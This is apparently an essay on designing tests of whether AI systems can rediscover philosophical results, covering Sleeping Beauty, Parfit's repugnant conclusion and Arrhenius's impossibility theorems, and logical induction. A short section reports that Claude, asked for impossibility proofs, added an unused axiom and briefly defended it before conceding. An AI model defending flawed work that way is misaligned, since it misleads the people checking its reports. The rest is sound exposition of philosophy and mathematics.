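The proof takes one line. The coin can't have landed heads if she is awake on Tuesday, so

P(heads) = P(heads | Monday) × P(Monday) + 0 × P(Tuesday).

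If Beauty's credence in heads given that it is Monday is 1/2, then P(heads) is half of P(Monday), so P(heads) is 1/2 only if she is certain that it is Monday. Elga rejects the claim that P(heads) is 1/2, and Lewis rejects the claim that the conditional credence is 1/2. A system that also states Elga's first equality, that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely given tails, can derive Elga's 1/3 for heads and Lewis's 2/3 for heads given Monday.

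The phrase "conditional on" is essential. Someone who follows the Halfer Rule thinks Beauty's credence should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, but must accept that her credence conditional on its being Monday is higher before she learns this. Equating the two in the key would presuppose that she should update by conditioning, which these halfers deny.

If the prompt described the set-up, this key would not test most of the original achievement, as with Newcomb's boxes. A tester could instead ask whether a rational person's confidence in something can change when she has learned nothing unexpected and made no mistake. To answer as Elga did, the system would have to think of a case where someone loses track of the time and see why that matters. The cutoff would need to be well before 1995, when Piccione and Rubinstein submitted their article, because Zuboff's unpublished work is older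 and its circulation is hard to trace.

The link that Briggs found could be a second, more demanding target. The key would be that if Beauty expects to choose the same way at every awakening, and her choice is no evidence about the coin, a causal thirder and an evidential halfer will accept the same bets. A system that worked this out would have connected two disputes that look unrelated. But the key would leave open which credence is correct, and it wouldn't cover Conitzer's variant. The prompt would also need to explain the two decision theories to a system with a cutoff before the 1970s.

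A number alone should not earn credit under either key. A system that calls the question ambiguous should pass under the first key if it shows which assumptions lead to each answer.

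## The repugnant conclusion and the impossibility theorems of population ethics

The safest answer key for Sleeping Beauty is a short list of claims that cannot all be true. Philosophers have been proving results of this kind since the 1980s in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One such comparison is between a future with ten billion people and one with a hundred billion. Derek Parfit set much of the agenda in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, and *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* calls him the field's founding father.

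Parfit compared two imaginary populations. In one, at least ten billion people all have excellent lives. In the other, a much larger number of people have lives barely worth living. The repugnant conclusion, as he called it, is that the second population is better if it is large enough and other things are equal. He thought this was unacceptable.

The simplest argument for the conclusion uses total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Suppose a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 1 is barely worth living and a life at 100 is excellent. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, while two trillion people at 1 have a total of two trillion, so total utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher. More generally, if n people live at level h, a population at any lower positive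 level e has a greater total whenever it has more than n × h/e members.

### Sidgwick, McTaggart and Broad

Philosophers had noticed this implication, or something close to it, long before Parfit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who pointed out that utilitarians should want the population to grow until total happiness is at its maximum, which may be well past the point where average happiness is highest. The quotation comes from the 1907 edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874.

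In 1927, J. M. E. McTaggart made a similar point about a single life. He imagined a creature with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain, and concluded that its life would be worth more than an excellent human life if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he accepted it.

Broad (1930), in *Five types of ethical theory*, came closest. He wrote that if utilitarianism is true, we have a duty to make a community larger and each of its members less happy whenever this increases total happiness at all. He thought that doing so "would quite certainly be wrong". He didn't extend the example to lives barely worth living, but the same reasoning leads there.

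A tester could safely put the implication of total utilitarianism in an answer key, because anyone can check the sums, but it would be a poor target for rediscovery. The training text for talkie runs to the end of 1930, so it may include both Broad and McTaggart. TypewriterLM's cutoff of 1913 excludes those two books but not Sidgwick's, and even TimeCapsuleLLM's cutoff of 1875 comes a year after Sidgwick's first edition, which may already have contained the remark. A model trained on none of these books could still derive the implication from a definition of total utilitarianism and some multiplication.

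Broad used the implication as an objection to utilitarianism, and in that passage he doesn't ask whether people who reject utilitarianism face the same problem. Parfit found that it is very hard for them to avoid, which is the more interesting discovery to test for.

### The mere addition argument

Suppose n people all live at level 10. Now add n more people at level 4, without affecting the first group. The new people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off, so it is hard to see how adding them could make the outcome worse. Then compare this unequal population with one of the same size in which everyone lives at 8. The equal population has higher average welfare (8 rather than 7) and no inequality, so it seems better. In that case, 2n people at 8 are better than n people at 10.

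We can repeat both steps, starting with the 2n people at 8. Each round in the table doubles the population by adding people at 40% of the round's starting welfare level, then brings everyone to 80% of that level.

| Round | Population at the start | People added | Population after levelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n at 10 | n at 4 | 2n at 8 |
| 2 | 2n at 8 | 2n at 3.2 | 4n at 6.4 |
| 3 | 4n at 6.4 | 4n at 2.56 | 8n at 5.12 |
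| 10 | 512n at 1.34 | 512n at 0.54 | 1,024n at 1.07 |

After ten rounds, the argument reaches a population about a thousand times as large as the first, with roughly a tenth of the first population's average welfare. More rounds would bring average welfare as close to zero as we like.

The adding step relies on the mere addition principle, that extra people with lives worth living do not make an outcome worse if nobody else is affected. The levelling step relies on non-anti-egalitarianism, the principle that if two populations are the same size, the one with perfect equality and higher total welfare is better. Joining the steps requires transitivity, the principle that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Someone could accept all three principles without being a utilitarian.

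The first step has a gap. The mere addition principle implies that the enlarged population is not worse than the original, but this doesn't make it at least as good, because the two might not be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore adds the assumption that any two populations can be compared. A simpler repair is to strengthen the principle so that it implies the enlarged population is at least as good as the original.

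For people who distrust mere addition, the argument can also start with a change that benefits everyone who already exists. The first n people rise from 10 to 11, and n people are added at 4. The average is then 7.5, so levelling everyone to 8 is still an improvement. Anyone who rejects the first step must now say that the outcome got worse even though all the existing people benefited and all the newcomers have lives worth living.

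The economist Yew-Kwang Ng formalized this kind of reasoning in 1989. According to Spears and Budolfson in *Repugnant conclusions*, he proved that any plausible ranking of populations must imply the repugnant conclusion, violate mere addition, or violate non-anti-egalitarianism.

### Arrhenius's theorems

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved a series of such results with weaker and more carefully stated conditions. Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, showed that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. His proofs are hard to read, and Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, rewrote six of them in a more compact form. The second is the easiest to follow. It has three conditions:

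- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with the higher welfare level is better.
- **Dominance Addition:** if everyone in an equal population moves to a higher level and extra people come into existence with lives worth living, the result is at least as good as before.
- **Inequality Aversion:** take any group of people at a high level and any two lower levels. If enough other people live at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone in both groups to live at the middle one.

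Thomas also assumes transitivity. In an example of the proof, we start with ten billion people at level 100 and count levels 1, 2 and 3 as barely worth living.

1. Raise the ten billion to 101 and add C people at level 1. By Dominance Addition, this is at least as good as the original population.
2. Bring everyone to level 2. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good as the population in step 1, provided C is large enough.
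3. Raise everyone to level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better than the population in step 2.
4. By transitivity, ten billion people plus C, all at level 3, are better than ten billion people at 100.

This is the repugnant conclusion. The theorem leaves the size of C open. For a person who approves of levelling whenever it leaves total welfare unchanged, 990 billion is enough, because 10 billion × 101 + 990 billion × 1 equals 1,000 billion × 2. Someone who cared more about preserving excellent lives might demand a million times as many, and the proof would still work. Only a person who thinks no number is large enough can reject the second step.

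A tester could use the theorem almost unchanged, with an answer key stating that these three conditions and transitivity imply the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers can agree with this key whether they accept the conclusion or give up one of the conditions to avoid it. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) play down the importance of the repugnant conclusion but still treat it as proven that avoiding it means giving up some highly plausible principle.

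Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition in a weaker form, on which the original population is not better than the enlarged one. As Thomas points out, the proof then shows only that the ten billion excellent lives are not at least as good as the larger population. This is weaker than the repugnant conclusion, though still a problem for anyone hoping to avoid it. An answer key would be wrong if it paired the weaker condition with the repugnant conclusion itself.

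Experts can also get much longer proofs wrong. Arrhenius published a proof of the sixth theorem, the one he favoured, in 2009 and 2011, and Thomas later found a mistake in it. The same conditions imply a slightly weaker conclusion that is almost as repugnant. A tester who had used the published version as an answer key would have marked down a system that gave the correct result. The three-step theorem is a safer choice, and translating it into Lean would take modest work.

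### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

Parfit hoped for a "theory X" that would avoid the repugnant conclusion without implying anything else as bad. Some philosophers are still looking for one. Hyde's *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, for instance, argues against Arrhenius's theorem to leave room for it. If the proof is valid, a successful theory X would have to violate either transitivity or one of the theorem's conditions, and the known ways of doing so have unpleasant consequences.

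Average utilitarianism ranks populations by welfare per person, so it violates Dominance Addition. In the proof's first step, average welfare falls from 100 to 2 if C is 990 billion. But few philosophers can accept another implication of average utilitarianism, that a world containing one person in constant torment, at −100, is worse than a world containing a million people at −99.

Another way to reject Dominance Addition is to set a critical level above zero and count each life by how far it is above or below that level. With a critical level of 5, each person at level 1 makes the outcome worse by 4, so no number of them could outweigh the ten billion. But adding 100 people at level 4 would make an outcome worse by 100, while adding one wretched person at −20 would make it worse by only 25. Adding the wretched person would therefore be better, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion.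 It also follows from Ng's compromise between total and average utilitarianism, in which each extra life counts for less as the population grows.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Parfit (2016) defended a strong form of lexical superiority, the idea that some amount of a higher good can be worth more than any amount of a lower one. In an earlier illustration, he imagined that as excellent lives are replaced by barely worthwhile ones, people first lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only muzak and potatoes are left. On this view, no quantity of muzak and potatoes can make up for the loss. Inequality Aversion would then fail, because no number of gains to the worst off would justify the losses to the best off.

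Lexical superiority has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose we line up possible days from the most wonderful to the dullest, each only slightly worse than the one before, perhaps by a single pinprick. Arrhenius showed in 2005 that if some number of the best days is better than any number of the dullest, then somewhere in the line some number of one kind of day is better than any number of the next kind, even though the two differ by only something like a pinprick.

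Thomas notes that Inequality Aversion gets some of its appeal from the assumption that small steps connect all levels of welfare. A defender of lexical superiority can deny that assumption, though philosophers have since proved related theorems about risky choices that don't require it. Others, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have questioned transitivity instead. Rejecting transitivity blocks the proof but makes it hard to say which of several outcomes is best.

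### Whether anyone has to avoid it

A third possible key, after the implication of total utilitarianism and the conflict between principles, is the verdict that an acceptable theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion. For decades much of the field took this for granted. In 2021, 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, published a joint statement against it. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion*, agreed on three points:

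- A theory is not inadequate just because it implies the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
- Other features of a theory matter too, and may turn out to be decisive.

They did not agree that the conclusion is true, and they took no position on total utilitarianism, population policy, or even whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. Some doubt that the conclusion is well defined, because it may not be clear what a life worth living is outside a particular context. Others think it doesn't matter much, since the enormous population it requires could probably never exist, and rival theories may agree about every choice we actually face.

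The philosophers Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of the signatories, and Michael Huemer, who did not sign, both accept the conclusion outright and read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for it. They also offer reasons to distrust the feeling that it is repugnant. One is that we may picture ourselves as members of each population and prefer the one in which we would be better off. Huemer adds that people are bad at grasping very large numbers and at seeing how small benefits add up, and that they may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Tännsjö thinks that the lives of comfortable people today may not be much better than barely worth living.

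These explanations have some force, but the doubt about large numbers also applies to the argument for the conclusion. Inequality Aversion is a claim about what would be best if enough people lived at the lowest level, and "enough" might mean trillions. Someone who distrusts her reaction to trillions of dull lives has a similar reason to distrust her approval of equalizing welfare in a population that large.

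Other reasons aren't psychological. Zuber and colleagues mention an argument that average utilitarianism also has repugnant implications once we include people whose lives the choice doesn't affect, such as past generations. Suppose a million such people lived at welfare level 0. Adding 100 people at level 100 would raise the average to about 0.01, while adding 20,000 at level 1 would raise it to about 0.02, so average utilitarianism favours the 20,000 barely worthwhile lives. If this argument is right, rejecting total utilitarianism because of the repugnant conclusion may not lead to a theory that does any better.

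On the other side, Broad found it plain that such a trade would be wrong, and Parfit's examples of Mozart and Venice suggest that this is because the best things in life would disappear. Parfit later became more cautious about relying on that reaction. In a 2017 remark quoted by Zuber and colleagues, he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because a strong argument can't be dismissed just by calling its conclusion implausible. A year earlier he had still been trying to avoid the conclusion, but by defending a view about value that would block the argument.

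The joint statement drew objections online. Some readers thought it odd for philosophers to publish what was largely a declaration of opinion, and worried that it would pressure people who disagreed. One pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, so another 30 equally prominent people might have signed the opposite statement. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, replied that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics and does more than ask researchers to shift their attention.

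The objection about sampling is correct, because the 29 signatures don't show what share of the field rejects the verdict. They do show that a good many specialists reject it, which is enough to keep it out of an answer key, but they don't support a key with the opposite verdict. Tännsjö accepts the repugnant conclusion and Parfit rejected it, so a grader who required either answer would fail one of them.

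Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) relies on a verdict that is harder to dispute. Its condition is slightly stronger than avoiding the very repugnant conclusion, that a population in which some people have terrible lives and everyone else has a life barely worth living can be better than one full of excellent lives. Total utilitarianism implies this too. A billion people at −100 and just over 1.1 trillion at level 1 have a higher total than ten billion at 100. More philosophers probably want to avoid this conclusion than the original one, but a total utilitarian still has to accept it, so it also belongs in the key as something that follows from the conditions.

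### A prompt that starts from Broad

To test whether a system can find the conflict between principles, we could give it Broad's objection and ask whether people who still think welfare matters can escape the objection by giving up utilitarianism. The system would then start roughly where a reader of Broad did in 1930. It would have to find the principles that lead back to the repugnant conclusion and notice that non-utilitarians hold them too. Having Broad's book in the training data would be harmless, since the prompt already supplies what the system might have copied from it.

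The cutoff needs to be much earlier than *Reasons and Persons*. Bill Anglin published *The Repugnant Conclusion* in 1977, seven years before Parfit's book, and Jan Narveson had written on utilitarianism and new generations in 1967. A cutoff in the early 1960s would be safer. The vintage models of 2026 easily meet this requirement, and the proof uses only mathematics available to a reader in 1930.

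Grading would be harder than checking a proof. Ng and Arrhenius used different conditions, and a system might find others, so the answer key should accept any valid proof of inconsistency among conditions that people would be reluctant to give up. Such a proof is easy if the conditions don't have to be plausible, so the grader has to judge whether they are, and whether the result is more than a disguised restatement of one of them.

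### Proofs written by Claude

One essayist expects AI systems to be worse at philosophy than at subjects where people can check their answers, but suggested that impossibility proofs might be an exception. The mathematics in these proofs is usually easy, and the hard part is finding an instructive set of conditions. An AI system could search through many combinations and leave people to decide which condition to give up.

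The essayist ran three sessions with Claude, giving different guidance in each, and checked the proofs only quickly. The first proof purported to show that uncertainty about which moral theory is true does not help anyone escape Arrhenius's theorem. The essayist found this somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious. A commenter added that Claude had introduced an axiom the proof never used, nearly admitted this, and then tried to defend the axiom before conceding the point.

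The second proof concerned theories that aim both to maximise welfare and to reduce the most severe complaints individuals could make. Claude argued that any such theory must either violate transitivity or reduce to a single scale of value. The essayist judged the proof uninteresting because the result followed entirely from how Claude had defined complaints and didn't depend on the part about welfare. Claude had noticed this without being asked.

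In the third, Claude gave five conditions for the behaviour of a well-designed AI agent and showed that no agent could meet all of them. The result turned out to be a trivial special case of a 1970 theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule for social choice can both guarantee each person control over some private matters and always respect unanimous preferences.

Three sessions with one model are very little evidence, and nobody appears to have published a larger trial as of October 2026. Newer models may well do better, since they have improved so much at mathematics. The essayist suggested having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and using another copy to discard trivial extensions of known results. Claude's training data certainly included discussion of Arrhenius and probably of Sen, so even much better proofs would not have been a rediscovery of their theorems.

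The faults that the essayist and the commenter found are still worth checking for in a rediscovery test. A grader could delete each condition in turn and see whether the proof still works. This would have exposed the unused axiom in the first proof and the unnecessary part of the second. The grader could then ask several philosophers which of the remaining conditions they would give up. If they all immediately chose the same one, the system would have found a reason to reject that condition, which is a smaller achievement than finding a conflict like Arrhenius's. In response to his, average utilitarians give up Dominance Addition, Parfit gives up Inequality Aversion, and Tännsjö keeps them all and accepts the repugnant conclusion.

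## Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can meet a certain set of conditions. In 2016, a group of AI safety researchers proved a positive result, that an algorithm can meet a demanding standard for reasoning about mathematical claims nobody has yet proved. Anyone with the training can check the proof. Whether the standard is the right one is a philosophical question that few philosophers seem to have tried to answer.

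### Doubt about a calculation

A person who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi would probably say that it has a one in ten chance of being a 7. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, expects mathematicians to be similarly unsure about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, which is too remote for anyone to look up. The standard laws of probability rule out this kind of uncertainty, even though it seems reasonable.

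Those laws require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the millionth digit of pi is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". Its probability must be at least as high as that of "1 + 1 = 2", which is 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives "the digit is not a 7" a probability of 1. So a person whose probabilities obey the laws is already certain of every digit of pi, and of the truth or falsity of every conjecture that the axioms of mathematics settle. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

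Dutch book arguments, the usual defence of the laws, require the same thing. Suppose you think 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has done the calculation will buy the ticket from you if the digit is a 7 and sell it to you if it isn't. You lose either way, even though your only fault is not having done a long calculation.

Mathematicians have this kind of doubt all the time. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart, and Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say Zhang's proof tempted them to become more confident in the conjecture, and ask how much more confident they should have been. Probability theory doesn't answer this question, because it already gives the conjecture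 a probability of 0 or 1 if the axioms settle it.

### Good, Gaifman and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker laws for reasoners with limited time. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to give coherent probabilities (ones that obey the laws) to the sentences of a formal language. He also proposed that the probability of a general claim should be the limit of the probabilities of its instances taken together:

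P(F holds of every number) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F holds of 0, 1, 2, … and n).

Coherence in this sense describes the probabilities a reasoner should reach after thinking forever, so it can't be used to decide what to believe about the millionth digit when time to think is limited.

Even as a description of where thinking should end, the approach calls for probabilities that no computer can calculate. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a system that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. They show that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function. If one could, "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Arithmetic can define anything a computer can calculate, so no computer can calculate the function either.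 When Mercier and colleagues replace truth with provability, they find probabilities that arithmetic can define but a computer still can't calculate.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a more modest proposal in 1967, that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once she has recognised it. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can then give a probability of 1/10 to its being a 7 without breaking any law. But Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't determine which probabilities to have before the calculation. A person who was 99% sure of a 7 for no reason wouldn't be breaking any law either. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested, also in 1967, that people should base their probabilities on how often similar claims are true, which again gives 1/10, but this is hard to turn into a precise rule.

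Philosophers of science encountered the problem of logical omniscience when they discussed the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the shift long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists rightly counted it as strong evidence for the theory. A logically omniscient person would already have known what every possible theory implied about Mercury when she heard about the shift, so she could never have discovered that an old fact supported a new theory. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey both suggested in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience might explain how old evidence can support a new theory.

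### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started from Hacking's idea that the Dutch book argument sets too strict a standard. They require a reasoner to be safe only from bookmakers whose strategies an efficient program could carry out.

"Logical Induction" describes a market that opens every day, forever, and sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents 75% confidence. A program slowly publishes theorems as the market runs. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

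A trader is a program that places orders to buy and sell shares each day based on the prices so far. It must compute its orders for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

We judge a trader by what its cash and shares would be worth under each way of labelling the sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits meets the logical induction criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it a logical inductor.

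Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then. Every share is now worth $1, so the trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000. This market fails the criterion because the trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one set of ten shares must be worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

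### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can run a market that meets the criterion. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders. The algorithm pairs every possible program with every possible time limit and ignores any program that exceeds its limit.
2. Give each trader a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, as if each budget belonged to a separate trader. Scale down its orders whenever they could lose more than the budget.
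3. Combine the traders into one large trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Only the first n traders take part on day n, so the calculation is finite.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from its orders on day n, whichever sentences are true.

The weights in the third step ensure that the budgeted traders cannot lose more than $2 in total. If any one of them could make unlimited gains, those gains, even scaled down, would eventually outweigh the others' losses, and the combined trader would exploit the market too. But the fourth step limits the combined trader's total gains to $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). So no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

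It isn't obvious that the prices in the fourth step exist, because the trader's orders depend on the prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth selling at any other price. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would place an order at every price.

The definition of a trader therefore requires its orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. To deal with many sentences at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem. It defines a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, but keeps all prices between $0 and $1. The theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those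 prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of properties from the criterion, mostly by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. The simplest is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents every time. The limits obey the standard laws of probability, and every theorem has a limit of 1.

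A more surprising theorem concerns patterns in what is provable. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out an endless list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which may take far longer to prove than to write down. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows,

where Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth theorem on day n. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though there is no general proof that it does. A logical inductor will eventually give a high price each day to the claim that the program's next output is 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could finish running it. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of them, wait for the proof, collect its dollar and repeat.

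The criterion also implies a form of calibration. Take a list of sentences that the axioms either prove or refute, and suppose that for infinitely many n, the market prices the nth sentence at about 80 cents on day n. If the proportion of true sentences among those converges, it converges to about 80%. But it may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block have the same truth value, which depends on a digit of pi that is too hard to calculate, so 50 cents is a sensible price for each. Yet at the end of every block, at least 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value.

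The criterion also supports Savage's answer about pi, with two qualifications. The digits must be too remote for a trader to calculate, since a polynomial-time program could find the nth digit by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. They must also assume that no efficient method can predict which of these digits are 7s. On that assumption, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

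### The cost in time

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by trying one set after another, and tests each set against every possible combination of truth values for the sentences involved. Fifty sentences have more than a quadrillion combinations. The paper gives no formula for the running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the candidate prices.

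Another limit, which a faster computer would not remove, is that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor's prices will take to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, how long its price would take to get close to $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then test whether the sentence is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles somewhere below $1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic for every sentence.

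### Whether this is the right standard

The proofs establish that some algorithm meets the criterion and that anything meeting it has the properties above, but not that a person or program with limited time *ought* to meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts.

Their argument for this starts from 17 features that they and earlier writers had wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They then showed that ten others follow. This is impressive because many of the ten look unrelated to betting and were on other people's lists decades earlier. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the group had compiled the list of 17.

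Three of the remaining features are missing. The algorithm is inefficient, and it can't decide which questions are worth thinking about. It also never becomes certain of an unprovable general claim, however many instances it checks, though Gaifman thought a good reasoner should. Garrabrant and colleagues can reply that no algorithm could do better here without giving up something else. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) constructs probabilities that meet Gaifman's demand, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computer can even approximate them. The final two features are making sense of old evidence and reasoning about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, as functional decision theory requires. Garrabrant and colleagues regard both as unclear.

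The most serious objection is that the guarantees hold only in the limit. Someone could change a logical inductor's prices in any way for the first trillion days and it would still meet the criterion, so no finite set of beliefs can violate it. Like Hacking's proposal, the criterion therefore permits someone to be 99% confident, for no reason, that the millionth digit of pi is a 7.

Defenders can point out that the theorem about patterns concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n, which is much more demanding than getting every sentence right eventually. They can also say that a standard may be useful even if nobody can tell when a reasoner has met it. For example, many researchers treat Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction as a model of ideal learning from data, though no computer can carry it out exactly. These replies show why the criterion is worth studying, but the criterion still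 doesn't determine what we should believe about a particular calculation today. The lack of a general waiting time doesn't justify this gap, since a different standard might still rule out some absurd beliefs on the first day.

The choice of polynomial time is also partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter limit on traders would give a less capable but faster inductor, and a looser limit would give a more capable but slower one. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) constructs a rival model of fair bets on unproved statements, and comments that using such probabilities in mathematics would involve some inherent subjectivity. If he is right, two sensible people might give different probabilities to the same conjecture without either being mistaken. The same is true of logical inductors, which can disagree with one another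 for an arbitrarily long time.

### Agreement in a small community

It is unclear how many philosophers accept the criterion, because few seem to have discussed it in print and the PhilPapers survey had no question about it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter account and argues informally that if prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient program could find, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. This argument may be the best introduction to the criterion. But the people who use the idea still work mainly on AI safety or nearby parts of mathematics.

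More recent papers treat the criterion as respectable but not definitive. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls logical induction "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. It suggests using the theory for programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only if they could find a particular proof in time, while a logical inductor could become gradually more confident that the other program will cooperate. Mercier and colleagues (2026) think there is still no fully satisfying framework for computable probabilities over arithmetic. Their negative results don't conflict with logical induction, because a computer can calculate a logical inductor's prices on any given day, though not the limits they approach.

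This lack of attention matters much less for the theorems than for the standard, because competent checking is enough for the theorems. Published proofs can be wrong, as the mistake in Arrhenius's sixth theorem shows, and the full paper is more than 120 pages long. But the algorithm and the proof that it works take up only about ten pages, so a tester could have them checked independently or formalised in Lean.

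Neither proof nor agreement has settled the claim that this is the right standard. Vickers's 95% test can't help when most of the people a tester might poll have never read the definition. Even unanimity among those who have read it would count for little under Miller's conditions, because many of them share an interest in AI and learned the idea from the same few people. To find out whether the criterion stands up to criticism, a tester would have to ask philosophers of probability to study it, including those who think an ideally rational person would be logically omniscient.

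### Posing the problem or finding the criterion

An answer key for the problem needs no verdict on logical induction. Its core could be:

The standard laws of probability require anyone who is certain of a set of axioms to be certain of every mathematical truth that follows from them. So if someone who is certain of the axioms can reasonably be unsure how an unfinished calculation will turn out, reasonable degrees of confidence do not always obey those laws.

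Philosophers who think rationality requires logical omniscience could accept this, since they deny that such a person is fully reasonable. To pass, a system should give an example and show how the laws lead to certainty about it. Merely saying that people make mistakes in arithmetic should get no credit.

A prompt that asks how likely a remote digit of pi is to be a 7 would give most of this away, because the system would only need to notice the conflict. A better prompt would state the laws of probability and the Dutch book argument, then ask whether a sensible person could ever break the laws. A vintage model like talkie would need the argument in the prompt, because Frank Ramsey's version appeared in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti's in 1937. The laws are much older, so a reader in 1930 could probably have found the problem. Good's discussion in 1950 sets the latest possible cutoff, though a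 tester should also search earlier books on logic and probability, such as George Boole's of 1854, for precursors.

The key for the criterion could be:

An algorithm can assign probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic, and revise them daily, so that no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. The probability that any such algorithm gives to each sentence converges. For any list of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write out, the probability it gives to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

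This is a much harder target, and a vintage model would have no fair chance at it because the proof relies on ideas about computation from the 1930s and later. A cutoff at the end of 2013 would be more reasonable. The training data could then include Hacking, a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues that used betting markets for machine learning, and Scott Aaronson's 2013 argument that philosophers should pay attention to how long computations take. Garrabrant and colleagues had all of these. Nobody appears to have trained a model with this cutoff for such a test, but it could learn from a large amount of web text and might be far more capable than talkie.

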